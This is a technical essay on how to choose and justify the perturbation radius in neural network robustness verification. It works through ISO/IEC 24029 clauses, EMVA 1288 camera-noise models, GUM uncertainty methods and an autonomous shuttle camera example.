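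The draft's requirements don't bind anyone yet. ISO lists the draft as under development, at the stage where voting has closed, and Serbia's standards institute dates that stage to 28 April 2026. A notice on the draft forbids calling it an International Standard, and ISO may still change the wording.

### How large the perturbation must be

The 2021 report defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance "under any circumstances". No network can do that, since some disturbances hide the obstacle completely, but the report's workflow begins with a statement of goals that answers "To what degree is the system required to be robust?"

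ISO warns that such goals can be too vague. Its example is a network that must be robust to inputs unlike its training data. The same network might meet this goal fully or not at all, depending on the inputs. ISO's improved version adds that the inputs come from the same domain and may be physically realisable or hypothetical, and that a list of metrics applies. It still doesn't specify the size of the perturbation, so for the shuttle it would fit a test with 2 grey levels of noise as well as a test with 20.

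The 2023 standard comes closest to specifying a perturbation size in its example of local robustness. If a network correctly classifies an image as a car, the property can require the same label for every version of the image rotated by up to 5 degrees. ISO gives no reason for choosing 5 degrees and doesn't need one, because the example only shows what a local property looks like, but people are likely to cite it as a norm anyway.

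Whether the example's 5 degrees suits the shuttle depends on what tilts the camera. The 0.1 mm gap under the camera bracket tilts it by 0.057 degrees, about a ninetieth of that. If the shuttle's wheels are 1.5 m apart and it stops with two of them on a 15 cm kerb, it leans by 5.7 degrees, which is more than the example covers.

There is also no sensible way to convert the rotation into an ε. Rotating a 224-pixel image by 5 degrees moves a point at the middle of its edge by about 10 pixels. If the grey pole reaches that point, some wall pixels at level 150 become pole pixels at 120, so an L∞ ball needs a radius of at least 30 grey levels to contain the rotated image. But a ball that large also contains images in which the pole is invisible, because changing each pixel by 15 levels can bring both pole and wall to 135.

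Other numbers in the standard describe the domain, the set of inputs a network is meant to handle. A face-capture system, for example, may need faces of at least 40 by 40 pixels, typically with more than 70% of the face in view. For the shuttle, the description might cover obstacles between 2 and 50 m away in daylight. The assessor can use it to decide which frames can serve as x, but not to decide how far x′ may lie from x.

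The standard also recommends that a robustness specification bound the attributes that describe the domain. This gives little help in choosing a radius, because the standard defines a bounded domain as a set with a finite number of members. One of its examples is the set of all valid 8-bit colour images of a given size. For the shuttle's camera, the number of such images has more than 362,000 digits. Even a radius of 255 grey levels, which lets every pixel take any value, gives a bounded domain under this definition.

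An assessor can object to an excessive radius by citing a different ISO passage, although it is advice, not a requirement. In it, ISO describes a stability criterion (a test of whether the output stays the same) as well suited to a domain where "the expected answer is known to be similar", which is close to the idea of a label limit. In the dusk frame, a change of 4 grey levels can hide the pole, so a radius of 6 includes images with different correct answers, and the criterion no longer suits the region.

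### Leaving the size open

A developer can also follow the 2023 ISO standard without choosing a perturbation size, because it allows a stability property to be either closed ("is the variation under this threshold?") or open ("what is the largest stable domain?"). For the shuttle, the closed question might be whether the distance estimate stays within 1 m of its original value under changes of up to 6 grey levels. The open question is how large the changes can get before the estimate moves by more than 1 m, and the answer might be 9 levels at one frame and 5.5 at another.

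Those answers are critical radii, so a developer who reports them answers a legitimate question about the network but doesn't establish that the shuttle is safe to drive.

Practical guidance from the University of York has the same gap. In *Verification of the learned model*, Grese and Pasareanu explain how to use tools such as Marabou, a neural network verifier. They write δ for the change in the input, which is ε here. The tool can find the smallest change that alters a prediction, or prove that the network is robust to a specified change. They don't explain how to choose the specified change.

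Grese and Pasareanu's guidance describes one use for a radius that comes from the network. DeepSafe groups the data into clusters that each contain a single label, then looks for a radius around each cluster's centre within which the verifier can prove that the network assigns that label. They suggest using the resulting "safe regions" as guards while the system runs. If a frame falls outside every region, a safety controller could slow the vehicle or alert an operator.

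The system checks each frame as it arrives, so nobody has to predict the noise. But the guard is practical only if most frames fall inside a region. With 150,528 values per frame and a small radius around each centre, I expect so many frames to fall outside that the shuttle would request help for much of the day.

ISO's draft describes a method that uses the network to estimate a lower bound on the critical radius, the smallest perturbation that changes the network's decision. The draft recommends using such methods to compare models, but not on their own as an absolute assessment of robustness.

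For deliberate attacks, the draft's measure is the share of inputs that a network misclassifies under a "fixed maximum input perturbation". The draft gives no value for that maximum and no method for setting it.

Clause 7.3.3 of the 2023 standard, "Measuring perturbation impact", looks relevant, but it is outside ISO's free preview, so anyone who wants to cite it for a radius would need to buy the standard and read the clause first. The title suggests that the clause covers measuring the effect of a perturbation already chosen, though a title alone is weak evidence of what the clause contains.

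### Who chooses

ISO wrote the 2023 standard for AI developers and leaves it to them to know the expected output or find it another way, such as by simulation. The 2021 report adds that relevant stakeholders can approve the decision criteria, but it doesn't require this or list who the stakeholders are. For the shuttle, they might include the operator, the safety assessor and the city that owns the road.

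People are likely to disagree about the radius. The manufacturer may think that 5 grey levels is enough, while the operator, who has seen the lenses in November, wants 10. The 2023 standard suggests that experts can vote when they disagree about relevance, meaning which parts of an input ought to influence the output. The openly readable clauses have no similar procedure for disagreements about the size of a perturbation.

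The manufacturer also benefits from choosing smaller regions, because robustness is easier to prove over them. I think this is a good reason to get approval from someone who doesn't have to make the network pass, even though the report makes approval optional.

### What the developer has to write down

The 2021 report describes a workflow in which a team states its goals, plans the tests, runs them, analyses and interprets the results, and decides whether it has met its goals. Planning produces a testing protocol that includes the rationale, the design and the proposed analysis. For details of its content, ISO points to the plan that researchers write before a clinical investigation. A technical report contains no requirements, so an assessor can recommend this protocol but can't insist on it.

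If the tests fail, the team returns to an earlier step, where it may add goals, change metrics or plan new tests. This makes sense when the plan was poor, but it would also let a team that failed at a radius of 6 grey levels test again at 4. If the protocol is dated, readers can at least see that the radius changed.

The 2023 standard requires a set of clearly defined attributes to determine the domain, using "shall" where the draft (ISO, 2022) had the softer "needs to be". It also requires a stability criterion to define at least the input values it covers, the output values and the expected property. For networks that estimate a quantity, as the shuttle's does, ISO considers a sensitivity criterion especially suitable. A sensitivity criterion must define at least the domain and the thresholds on how much the output may vary.

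A specification for one frame would satisfy these requirements if it required the distance estimate to change by at most 1 m when each pixel value changes by up to 6 grey levels and stays between 0 and 255. It would still satisfy them if the 6 were replaced by 0.001, because these clauses don't require a reason for the size of the region.

ISO's draft comes closer to requiring a justification for the radius. It says that when a project begins, the developer should formally describe the type, variability and intensity of the challenge to the network's input, and should justify that description. For the shuttle, the type might be sensor noise that varies independently from pixel to pixel. The description of variability might say that noise rises at dusk, when the camera amplifies a weaker signal. The intensity might be 5 grey levels, justified by the measurements behind that number. This is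 the most useful sentence in the series for someone who wants to know where a radius came from, but the word "should" makes it a recommendation rather than a requirement.

Some of the draft's "shall" clauses get at the size indirectly:

- The organisation shall define and document the criteria for the atypical circumstances it considers. "Noise between 3 and 6 grey levels" would be a criterion. Unfortunately, "noisy images" might be one too.
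- It shall document and justify how it acquired its test data, including any algorithm that transformed the data. If the team added artificial noise to clean frames, the noise level is a setting of that algorithm and belongs in the record. The justification has to relate to the design of the dataset and the needs of the test method, so it might not mention the road at all.
- It shall also test meaningful combinations of perturbations. Suppose that noise changes a pixel by up to 5 grey levels and a flickering street lamp by up to 3. A radius of 6 covers either one alone, but together they can reach 8.

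After release, the organisation must still regularly collect data that represent the network's actual use and check them against the original thresholds, with the frequency depending on the risk. If the camera's noise bound rises from 5 to 7 grey levels as the sensor ages, a proof at radius 6 no longer covers it, and the organisation can discover this only by collecting new data from the camera.

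### The threshold that the draft requires

The draft's strict language about thresholds applies to how good the results must be, for example that at most 1% of frames may fail. Readers can easily confuse this threshold with the perturbation size, which describes what happens to the input, for example noise of up to 6 grey levels.

The draft uses several kinds of threshold, including limits on the drop in performance between expected and unexpected conditions, the share of test cases that fail, and the estimated probability that the network violates a robustness property. It requires the organisation to set each threshold before the assessment, based on the task, the domain, the context and existing knowledge, and to justify the choice.

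A hypothetical test of the shuttle's network on 2,000 frames shows why a fixed threshold isn't enough. A frame fails if noise moves the distance estimate by more than 1 m, and the team set the threshold at 1% in advance.

| Noise in the test (grey levels) | Frames that fail | Failure rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 | 2 | 0.1% | Pass |
| Up to 4 | 11 | 0.55% | Pass |
| Up to 6 | 34 | 1.7% | Fail |

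If the team is still free to choose the noise level, it can pass by testing at 4, so the protection only works if the team fixes the noise level and the threshold together. The draft suggests this, since it calls specifying the perturbations the first step of an assessment and requires the organisation to document its robustness objectives at the start. But it explicitly requires only the threshold to be fixed before the assessment.

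The timing is also a weakness, because a team that sets no threshold at the start of the project must define one during development, considering a baseline evaluation of performance. By then the team may know that 1.7% of frames fail, and a 2% threshold will seem natural. The assessor would have to rely on the justification to catch this.

A failure rate from such a test is also weaker evidence than a verifier's proof, because the test tries only a few random noise patterns on each frame. ISO notes that methods that estimate the probability of a violation are not sound, meaning they provide no guarantee. Meeting a 1% failure threshold under random noise therefore doesn't allow a developer to claim that a verifier would prove 99% of frames robust.

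### Top-down and bottom-up

The draft distinguishes two ways of finding the perturbations that matter. The top-down process breaks the intended domain into parts. For an autonomous vehicle, ISO divides the environmental conditions into weather, lighting and road conditions. The bottom-up process uses disturbances observed in real data, such as records of system failures, to improve the description of the domain.

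ISO recommends the top-down process at the start of a project, when there may be no field data. During development, the team adjusts its risks and domain definitions as it learns more, a process the draft describes as typically bottom-up.

Listing the conditions in the intended domain and recording drives catch different omissions. If the engineers develop the shuttle between April and September, their recordings will contain no snow, but anyone who lists the weather in the domain will think of it. Few people would list LED street lamps as a lighting hazard, but a recording from the first night drive might show dark bands across the image because the lamps flicker faster than the eye can see.

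Neither process, as the draft defines it, produces a radius. Breaking down the domain gives an entry such as "low sun", and somebody still has to work out how much glare the braking system can tolerate. Field data come closer, because an engineer can measure how much frames of the same scene differ, but the draft has no rule for turning those differences into a limit. It doesn't specify how many recordings are enough, or whether the limit should cover 99% of the disturbances or 99.9999%.

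### Aviation, road vehicles and EU law

Aviation regulators are still developing their AI framework. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to Chapter III, Section 2 of the EU AI Act. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the agency as planning a second proposal to link this general framework to existing aviation rules. The strictness of the assurance requirements would depend on a system's authority and its effect on safety. Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the agency was moving toward requirements for specific domains.

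If aviation ever gets a standard perturbation size, I expect it to appear in a document for a specific kind of equipment. A general document has to cover many kinds, and a noise limit that suits a runway camera has no meaning for a system that reads maintenance records.

The 2021 report cites ISO 26262, the main standard on the functional safety of electronics in road vehicles, as an example of a standard that requires developers to justify the design, implementation and testing of embedded software. ISO/PAS 8800 covers safety and AI in road vehicles. Both documents apply to many vehicles and sensors, so the noise limit for one camera on one shuttle has to come from its manufacturer.

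Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of robustness, but it doesn't specify how large an input change a system must withstand. That detail is left to European standards, including the draft prEN 18229-2 on robustness. The 2023 ISO standard may influence that work, because ISO prepared it together with the European standards committee on AI. The Council gave final approval to changes to the Act in June 2026 (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), so developers should check that they have the current text.

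### What an assessor can demand

ISO standards are voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a contract makes them binding. If the shuttle's manufacturer claims conformity with the 2023 standard, and has agreed to follow the draft as well, the assessor has the following support:

| Item | Verb | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly defined attributes for the domain | shall | 2023 standard |
| Limits on those attributes in the specification | should | 2023 standard |
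| The input region and the expected output behaviour | shall | 2023 standard |
| Type, variability and intensity of the disturbance, with a justification | should | Draft |
| A threshold on results, set in advance and justified | shall | Draft |
| Tests of meaningful combinations | shall | Draft |
| A record and justification of how the team produced its test data | shall | Draft |
| A particular perturbation size | none | None |

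Suppose the manufacturer submits a file containing only the claim "robust at ε = 0.0235, a value in line with the literature". The assessor can reject it under the 2023 standard because it doesn't define the region or the output tolerance. The file meets the requirement once the manufacturer adds that the norm is L∞, that pixel values run from 0 to 1, which frames it tested, and that the estimate may move by 1 m. With the pixel range stated, the assessor can also work out that the radius is 6 grey levels.

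The assessor still doesn't know why the radius is 6. The draft supports asking for a justification, but the manufacturer can reply that giving one is only a recommendation. An assessor who expects this reply should make the recommendation a condition of the contract before the work starts. The contract can also require the manufacturer to fix the noise level and the threshold on the same date.

Without such a condition, the assessor can still question the safety claim. If the manufacturer claims that the shuttle brakes correctly despite its camera's noise, it needs evidence of how large that noise is, however ISO words its guidance. The assessor can't demand a radius of 8 grey levels on the grounds that researchers use 8 for CIFAR-10, and the file's conformity with ISO/IEC 24029-2 doesn't justify the manufacturer's choice of 6.

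## Deriving a radius from sensor and measurement error

If an assessor asks why the shuttle's radius is 6 grey levels, the manufacturer's best answer is a set of measurements of the camera. Turning them into a radius takes five steps:

1. List the ways in which a recorded value can differ from the correct one: random noise, rounding, constant offsets, drift with temperature or age, and errors in calibration.
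2. Find the size of each error in a datasheet or by repeated measurement.
3. Work out what the preprocessing software does to each error before it reaches the network.
4. Choose the coverage level.
5. Choose the shape of the region.

For an image, the coverage level affects the radius less than preprocessing and the shape of the perturbation set do. Raising the coverage from 95% to 99.9999% of frames increases the shuttle's radius by about a third, while averaging neighbouring pixels before they reach the network can reduce it to a quarter.

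### How camera noise depends on brightness

The European Machine Vision Association (EMVA), an industry body, publishes a standard for measuring camera noise, EMVA 1288. EMVA (2021) models each pixel as a counter. Light arrives as photons, the pixel turns some of them into electrons, and the electronics convert the number of electrons into a grey level. Even in constant light the number of electrons varies randomly from one exposure to the next, and its variance equals its average. The electronics add noise that doesn't depend on the light, and rounding to a whole number adds a variance of 1/12. The total is

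σ² = K²σ_d² + 1/12 + K(μ − μ_dark)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise in grey levels, K is the gain in grey levels per electron, and σ_d is the noise without light, in electrons. μ is the average grey level, and μ_dark is the average with the lens covered. The first two terms are constant, and the last grows in proportion to brightness.

Suppose the shuttle's camera has a gain of 0.025 and a dark noise of 8 electrons. The constant part of the noise variance is then (0.025 × 8)² + 0.083, or 0.123. A wall 150 levels above the dark signal adds 0.025 × 150 = 3.75, for a total variance of 3.87 and a standard deviation of 1.97 levels.

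| Part of the image | Level above the dark signal | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep shadow | 10 | 0.37 | 0.6 |
| Grey pole | 120 | 3.12 | 1.8 |
| Wall | 150 | 3.87 | 2.0 |
| Bright sky | 240 | 6.12 | 2.5 |

A single value of 2 grey levels is right for the wall, somewhat low for the sky and three times too high for the shadow. An input box can account for these differences by giving each pixel a width that depends on its brightness. For simplicity, the calculations below mostly use 2 grey levels for every pixel.

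### Datasheets and repeated measurements

A datasheet that follows EMVA 1288 gives the gain and the dark noise, but the engineer has to check the units. A gain of 0.4 for a camera that records 12 bits per value (0 to 4,095) is a gain of 0.025 on the 8-bit scale, because one 8-bit level spans 16 of the 12-bit levels.

EMVA also lets the publisher choose whether the figures describe a typical camera, one particular camera, or a limit that the manufacturer guarantees, perhaps over the camera's lifetime, and the datasheet must state which. An operator with 40 shuttles needs the guaranteed limit, because a typical figure doesn't show how noisy the worst camera in the fleet is.

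To measure the noise, an engineer points the camera at an evenly lit surface, takes two frames at the same exposure and subtracts one from the other. Anything that is the same in both frames cancels. The variance of the difference is twice the variance of the noise in a single frame, so if the differences have a standard deviation of 2.83 grey levels, the noise has a standard deviation of 2.83/√2 = 2.0 grey levels. (EMVA's formula also corrects for a small change in average brightness between the frames.) Repeating this at several light levels and plotting the noise variance against brightness gives a straight line with slope K.

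Two frames from a megapixel sensor are enough to estimate the noise variance to within about 0.14%, but only for one camera at one brightness and temperature. Most of the work is in covering the conditions the shuttle will operate in.

The subtraction also hides some errors that matter to the network. Pixels differ slightly in offset and sensitivity, sometimes in patterns of rows or columns. EMVA doesn't count these differences as noise because they don't vary over time. But a network trained on frames from one camera will receive a different pattern when the manufacturer installs it behind another. Measuring this variation between cameras requires several of them, with many frames from each averaged to remove the noise.

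The dark signal also changes with temperature. The previous edition of the EMVA standard used a model in which the dark current doubled each time the temperature rose by a fixed amount. Many modern sensors don't follow that rule, so the 2021 edition requires only the measured data. Someone therefore has to measure the camera at the highest temperature it will reach, which may be well above the laboratory's if the camera is on a shuttle parked in the sun.

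A defective pixel needs separate treatment because its value may be wrong by up to 255 levels. EMVA asks for histograms of the deviations, so that each user can set a limit, and doesn't itself define when a pixel is defective. The shuttle's software can replace the values of known defective pixels with those of their neighbours. A separate property can cover a new defect by letting a few pixels take any value.

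### Correcting a known bias

The *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* (GUM), published by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM, 2008), advises correcting a systematic error whose size and direction are known. It warns against enlarging the stated uncertainty to cover the error instead.

Suppose the shuttle's camera reads 3 with the lens covered, when it should read 0. The software can subtract 3 from every value, which leaves only the uncertainty in the measured offset, perhaps 0.2 of a level if the engineer measured it well. Adding 3 to the radius instead would allow every pixel to be wrong by up to 3 levels in either direction, independently of its neighbours, and so include errors that a constant offset doesn't cause.

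The same note in the GUM distinguishes evaluating an uncertainty from setting a safety limit. For the shuttle, this means recording the operational bound and the margin above it separately. That way, if the team derives a bound of 5 levels and specifies 6, an assessor can question the extra level without re-examining the measurements.

### What preprocessing does to the noise

EMVA's model applies to raw values, in which noise is independent between pixels. It excludes images that have been denoised, sharpened or debayered (estimating each pixel's missing colours from its neighbours). Network inputs have usually been through at least one of these steps.

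For linear steps, a supplement to the GUM, JCGM (2011), gives the rule

U_out = C U_in Cᵀ

where U_in and U_out are tables of the variances and covariances before and after the step, and C contains the weights that the step applies. If the noise is independent and equally large everywhere, the noise in each output value is the input noise times the square root of the summed squared weights.

Averaging blocks of 4 by 4 pixels uses sixteen weights of 1/16. Their squares sum to 1/16, whose square root is 1/4, so noise of 2 grey levels falls to 0.5. A common sharpening filter multiplies a pixel by 5 and subtracts its four nearest neighbours. Its squared weights sum to 25 + 4 = 29, so it multiplies the noise by √29 ≈ 5.4, to 10.8 grey levels. An engineer who took the noise from the datasheet and overlooked the sharpening would set the radius more than five times too small.

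Averaging helps less if the neighbours' errors are correlated, as they are after debayering. If the errors of every two pixels in the block have a correlation of 0.2, the variance of the average is 4 × (1 + 15 × 0.2)/16 = 1. The standard deviation of the noise is then 1 grey level, twice the value for independent pixels.

Averaging also removes detail. If the shuttle's software averages an 896 by 896 sensor image down to 224 by 224, a distant pole two sensor pixels wide fills half of a 4 by 4 block, so its contrast with the wall falls from 30 grey levels to 15. The label limit falls with it, from 15 to 7.5. Averaging still helps, because the noise falls by a factor of four. For a pole one pixel wide, contrast also falls by a factor of four, so averaging doesn't help.

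Many cameras also apply a brightness curve that lightens the shadows. The curve multiplies the noise by its slope at each level. If the output is 255 × √(input/255), the slope is 2.5 at level 10 and 0.52 at level 240. The noise of 0.6 in the shadow becomes 1.5, and the noise of 2.5 in the sky becomes 1.3. The noise is then nearly uniform across the image, so one width for every pixel is a reasonable choice.

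For software without a simple formula, such as compression, the GUM supplement describes a Monte Carlo method that draws many random errors, runs the calculation on each and collects the results. The shuttle's engineers can more simply record frames of a still scene at the network's input.

### How many standard deviations

Metrologists turn a standard deviation into a limit by multiplying it by a coverage factor, k. The GUM recommends a k between 2 and 3 for most purposes. If the errors follow a normal distribution, k = 2 covers about 95% of them and k = 3 more than 99%, according to NIST, the US measurement institute. A standard deviation from only a few readings is itself uncertain, so it needs a larger factor. NIST warns that k = 2 may be too small for 95% coverage when there are fewer than about 11 effective degrees of freedom (for a simple series, the number of readings minus one).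 With eight readings, the correct factor for 95% coverage is 2.36.

These factors apply to a single measured quantity, but the shuttle's image has 150,528 values. With k = 3, about 0.27% of them, or roughly 400 per frame, fall outside their limits. A frame is inside the region only if all its values are within their limits, so practically no frame would be inside. The shuttle example's operational bound of 5 grey levels is 2.5 standard deviations of the unaveraged noise, and about 1,900 values per frame would exceed it.

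For a box that contains the whole image with probability 0.999, the calculation is as follows:

1. If the errors are independent and each value stays within its limit with probability q, all 150,528 stay within their limits with probability q^150,528.
2. Setting this equal to 0.999 gives q = 0.999^(1/150,528), which is 1 − 6.6 × 10⁻⁹. Each value may exceed its limit about once in 150 million frames.
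3. A normally distributed value lies more than 5.8 standard deviations from its average, in either direction, with that probability. So k = 5.8.
4. With noise of 2 grey levels, the L∞ radius is 5.8 × 2 = 11.6 grey levels, or 0.0455 on the 0 to 1 scale.
5. After averaging blocks of 4 by 4 pixels, the noise is 0.5 and the radius is 5.8 × 0.5 = 2.9 grey levels, or 0.0114.

The radius without averaging is larger than the customary 8/255, although noise of 2 grey levels is hardly visible. JCGM's 2011 supplement also has a rule that doesn't require independence. It divides the permitted failure probability, here 0.001, equally among the values and gives almost the same factor of 5.8.

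| Share of frames inside the box | Coverage factor | Radius without averaging | Radius with averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5.1 | 10.2 | 2.6 |
| 99.9% | 5.8 | 11.6 | 2.9 |
| 99.9999% | 6.9 | 13.7 | 3.4 |

At 30 frames per second, 99.9% coverage leaves one frame outside the region every 33 seconds on average. Whether that is acceptable depends on the failure rate the shuttle can tolerate. A stricter level enlarges the region only slightly because the normal distribution falls off steeply this far from its centre.

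That steepness is also a reason to doubt the normal model. The GUM warns that coverage levels near 1 are uncertain because the extreme ends of a distribution are poorly known, and real sensors may produce large errors more often than a normal distribution predicts. Each frame contains 150,528 values, so a short recording can test the model. Recording 10,000 frames of a still scene takes under six minutes, and under the normal model about 10 of them should contain a value more than 11.6 levels from its average. If 400 do, the model is wrong, and the engineer should take the limit from the recorded frames.

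The calculation also assumes that the region's centre x is free of noise. If x is an ordinary recorded frame, it is noisy too, and the difference between two recordings of the same scene has a standard deviation √2 times that of the noise in a single recording. This raises the radius from 11.6 to 16.4 grey levels, or from 2.9 to 4.1 with averaging. Using the average of 100 shots of a still scene as x avoids nearly all of this increase.

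At dusk, even averaging may not bring the radius below the label limit, which was at most 4 grey levels. If the camera raises its gain fourfold, to 0.1, the noise at the pole's level of 120 becomes 3.6 grey levels. Averaging reduces it to 0.9, and the radius is 5.2.

### Box or ball

In the L2 norm, the same noise in one frame has a typical length of 2 × √150,528, or about 776 grey levels. The length barely varies, with a standard deviation of about 1.4, because it combines so many independent errors. An L2 ball of radius 780 contains the noise in 99.9% of frames. The corners of the 11.6 box are about 4,500 from its centre, which is 5.8 times the typical length.

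The box therefore contains many images that noise will essentially never produce. In one, every value on the pole rises by 11.6 and every value on the wall falls by the same amount, which reduces the contrast in daylight from 30 levels to 6.8.

The L2 ball excludes the corners but allows the whole change to fall on a few values. A pole 3 pixels wide and 70 pixels tall has 630 values. Changing each by 30 levels makes the pole identical to the wall, and this change has an L2 size of 30 × √630 = 753. The ball of radius 780 therefore contains an image without the pole, but the specification still requires the network to report the obstacle. The box is the better choice here because it leaves the pole at least faintly visible.

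After averaging, the box radius of 2.9 leaves a contrast of 24 levels. The L2 radius falls to 195, enough to erase only about 42 of the pole's values, or 14 pixels.

A verifier looks for the worst image in the region, however improbable, but random noise is not chosen to cause errors. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, instead estimate an upper bound on the network's error that holds with high probability.

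### Errors that move every pixel together

Suppose the camera's exposure time can be wrong by up to 3%, which multiplies every pixel value by the same factor, between 0.97 and 1.03. The wall's value of 150 then changes by up to 4.5 levels and the pole's value of 120 by up to 3.6, always in the same direction, so the difference between them stays between 29.1 and 30.9.

An L∞ ball that contains these images needs a radius of 3% of 255, or 7.65 levels, to allow for the brightest values. Like the ball for the passing cloud, it also contains images that the error can't produce, including a daylight frame with half the contrast and a dusk frame without a visible pole.

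The GUM shows why shared errors can't be combined as if they were independent. In its example, a laboratory calibrates ten 1,000-ohm resistors against the same reference, which has an uncertainty of 0.1 ohm. Connected in series, the resistors have a total uncertainty of 1 ohm, because any error in the reference shifts all ten values in the same direction. Treating the errors as independent would incorrectly give 0.32 ohm.

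The difference is far greater in an image. The noise in the average brightness of the shuttle's frame is only 2/√150,528, or 0.005 grey levels, but a 3% exposure error changes that average by 4.5 levels if it is 150. Averaging blocks of pixels doesn't reduce the exposure error.

A box also fits correlated errors badly. The GUM supplement compares elliptical and rectangular regions that each contain two quantities with 95% probability. When the quantities are independent, the ellipse has an area of 26.6 and the rectangle 28.4. When they are strongly correlated, the ellipse shrinks to 11.8 but the rectangle grows to 40.1, and most of the rectangle covers unlikely combinations of values.

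The GUM's remedy is to make the shared influence an input in its own right. For the exposure error this gives a family of images with one parameter:

x′ = s · x, with s between 0.97 and 1.03

The region is now a line segment in a space of 150,528 dimensions. Since x is fixed, x′ depends linearly on s, so an engineer can build the formula into the network as an extra first layer and let the verifier vary s.

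A verifier that first converts the line segment into separate limits for each pixel loses the link between the pixels. Linear relaxation methods can keep it, since they carry linear formulas through the network and are exact for affine layers, as *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) explains. The paper uses the same idea for a whole camera, generating images from a few physical quantities whose ranges form a small box. Earlier image generators varied their images using random numbers with no physical meaning, so a proof over those numbers didn't show which conditions it covered. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, likewise criticise pixel-space balls for missing the low-dimensional structure of many real effects.

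The shuttle's error budget then looks like this, with invented sizes for the wall at level 150 after averaging:

| Error | Size in grey levels | How it enters the specification |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 2.9 | Separate limit for each value |
| Rounding to 8 bits after averaging | 0.5 | Separate limit for each value |
| Known offset of 3 levels | 0 after correction | The software subtracts it |
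| Drift and uncertainty of the offset | 1 | One offset b for all values |
| Exposure error of 3% | 4.5 | One factor s for all values |

The full region is x′ = s · x + b + n, where b is between −1 and 1 and each value of n is between −3.4 and 3.4. The software clips the result to between 0 and 255. A single L∞ ball containing all these errors would need a radius of about 12 grey levels, which would allow the pole's contrast to fall from 30 to 6. The region with shared parameters keeps the contrast at 22 or more.

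Noise, rounding and drift add up to 4.4 levels, so an operational bound of 5 levels is defensible for the averaged image if the specification treats exposure separately. If the limits for noise, exposure and offset each hold with probability 0.999, all three hold together with probability at least 0.997.

### Sensors with different units

The coverage factor is much smaller for networks that read only a few sensors. For three quantities and 95% coverage, the GUM supplement gives 2.39. But the readings have different units and errors, so each needs its own width.

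Suppose a second network on the shuttle checks the brakes from three readings, which the software scales to run from 0 to 1.

| Reading | Range | Standard deviation | Width (2.39 times) | Width after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0 to 12.5 m/s | 0.05 m/s | 0.12 m/s | 0.010 |
| Road slope | −10 to 10° | 0.2° | 0.48° | 0.024 |
| Brake temperature | 0 to 600 °C | 3 °C | 7.2 °C | 0.012 |

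To cover every sensor's error, an L∞ ball has to use the largest width, 0.024, for every reading. That would allow a speed error of 0.3 m/s, two and a half times the real limit, so the team might reject a good network because of errors that the speed sensor doesn't make. Using the smallest width, 0.010, would leave out more than half of the slope sensor's range of error.

Wong, Schneider and colleagues (2020) used a different perturbation radius for each of two sensors in *Neural Network Virtual Sensors for Fuel Injection Quantities with Provable Performance Specifications*. They trained a small network, with one hidden layer of 32 units, to estimate how much fuel an engine's injector had delivered. Its inputs were a series of readings from one sensor and a single reading from the other, all scaled to run from 0 to 1. They let each reading in the series vary by 1% and the single reading by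 0.1%, "based on the noise levels observed" in the measurements.

These percentages have no stated coverage level. If 1% is a limit that the sensor's error never exceeds, the region covers the noise, but if it is one standard deviation of normally distributed noise, about a third of individual readings lie outside. Anyone using the proof in a safety argument would have to find out which.

The study trained networks in four ways and reported the average relative error on 1,000 test cases. The table shows the average proven limit, which for each case is the largest error that noise within the widths can cause.

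| Training method | No noise | Random noise | Noise from an attack | Proven limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6.61% | 8.76% | 43.88% | 45.63% |
| With random noise added | 6.79% | 7.86% | 33.38% | 35.07% |
| Provably robust | 10.78% | 10.89% | 16.40% | 16.51% |
| Robust for large quantities only | 6.53% | 8.21% | 34.26% | 35.55% |

The provably robust method calculates a lower and an upper limit on the network's output over the whole region and trains on whichever is further from the correct value. If the correct value is 0.50 and the limits are 0.46 and 0.58, training penalises the error of 0.08. The method cut the worst-case error by almost two thirds, but made the network less accurate when there was no noise.

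Which network is better depends on the noise. Under random noise within the stated widths, the standard network's average error was 8.76%, lower than the robust network's 10.89%. The robust network does better only if the noise can take the harmful patterns that the attack found. Wong and colleagues concede that a fuel sensor may never meet worst-case noise in practice, and they value the proof mainly as a performance specification. That is reasonable for a supplier who has to state a limit, but the 45.63% is not a forecast of the standard network's errors on the road.

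The proven limits are also averages, so they don't bound the error of a single estimate. For the smallest fifth of fuel quantities, the robust network's limit averaged 34.52%, partly because the same absolute error is a larger share of a small quantity. Larger quantities matter more in practice, so the last method trained the network for robustness only between 60% and 100% of the maximum. In that range, the network had an error of about 3% without noise and a proven average limit of 10.69%, compared with a limit of 17.78% for the standard network.

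A box with a width for each reading still lets the readings in a series vary independently. If the first sensor's calibration is off by 1%, its whole series shifts together. The box contains that shift, so the proof covers it, but a separate parameter for the calibration error would allow a narrower box for the remaining error.

Citing sensor noise as a reason for verification does much less to justify a radius if the noise isn't measured. Le and Cao name sensor noise as a reason why local robustness matters, but choose their radii so that the certified share is high at the smallest radii and low at the largest. To contain the noise in every pixel of a 28 by 28 image 99.9% of the time, the radius must be about 4.8 times the noise's standard deviation. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, their middle MNIST radius of 0.007 would therefore cover noise with a standard deviation of at most 0.37 grey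 levels.

### The radius as a contract

The people who choose the sensors and the people who train the network often work in different teams or companies. Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess (2017), in *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks*, propose the perturbation bound as a contract between them. The network's developers prove that the network behaves correctly whenever the sensor error stays below the bound, and the sensors' designers guarantee that it does. Either team can then change its own part without consulting the other, as long as it still meets the contract.

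This gives the critical radius a legitimate use as a demand on the sensor, provided that somebody measures whether the sensor meets it.

Cheng and colleagues compute a bound for the whole network, whereas a critical radius applies to a single input. They consider every input for which the network gives one class at least α times the probability of any other class. Their bound is the largest sum of absolute changes to the input values that is certain to leave this class among the k most probable. Their experiments use k = 2, which allows another class to overtake the original one, so a contract for the shuttle would need a stricter condition.

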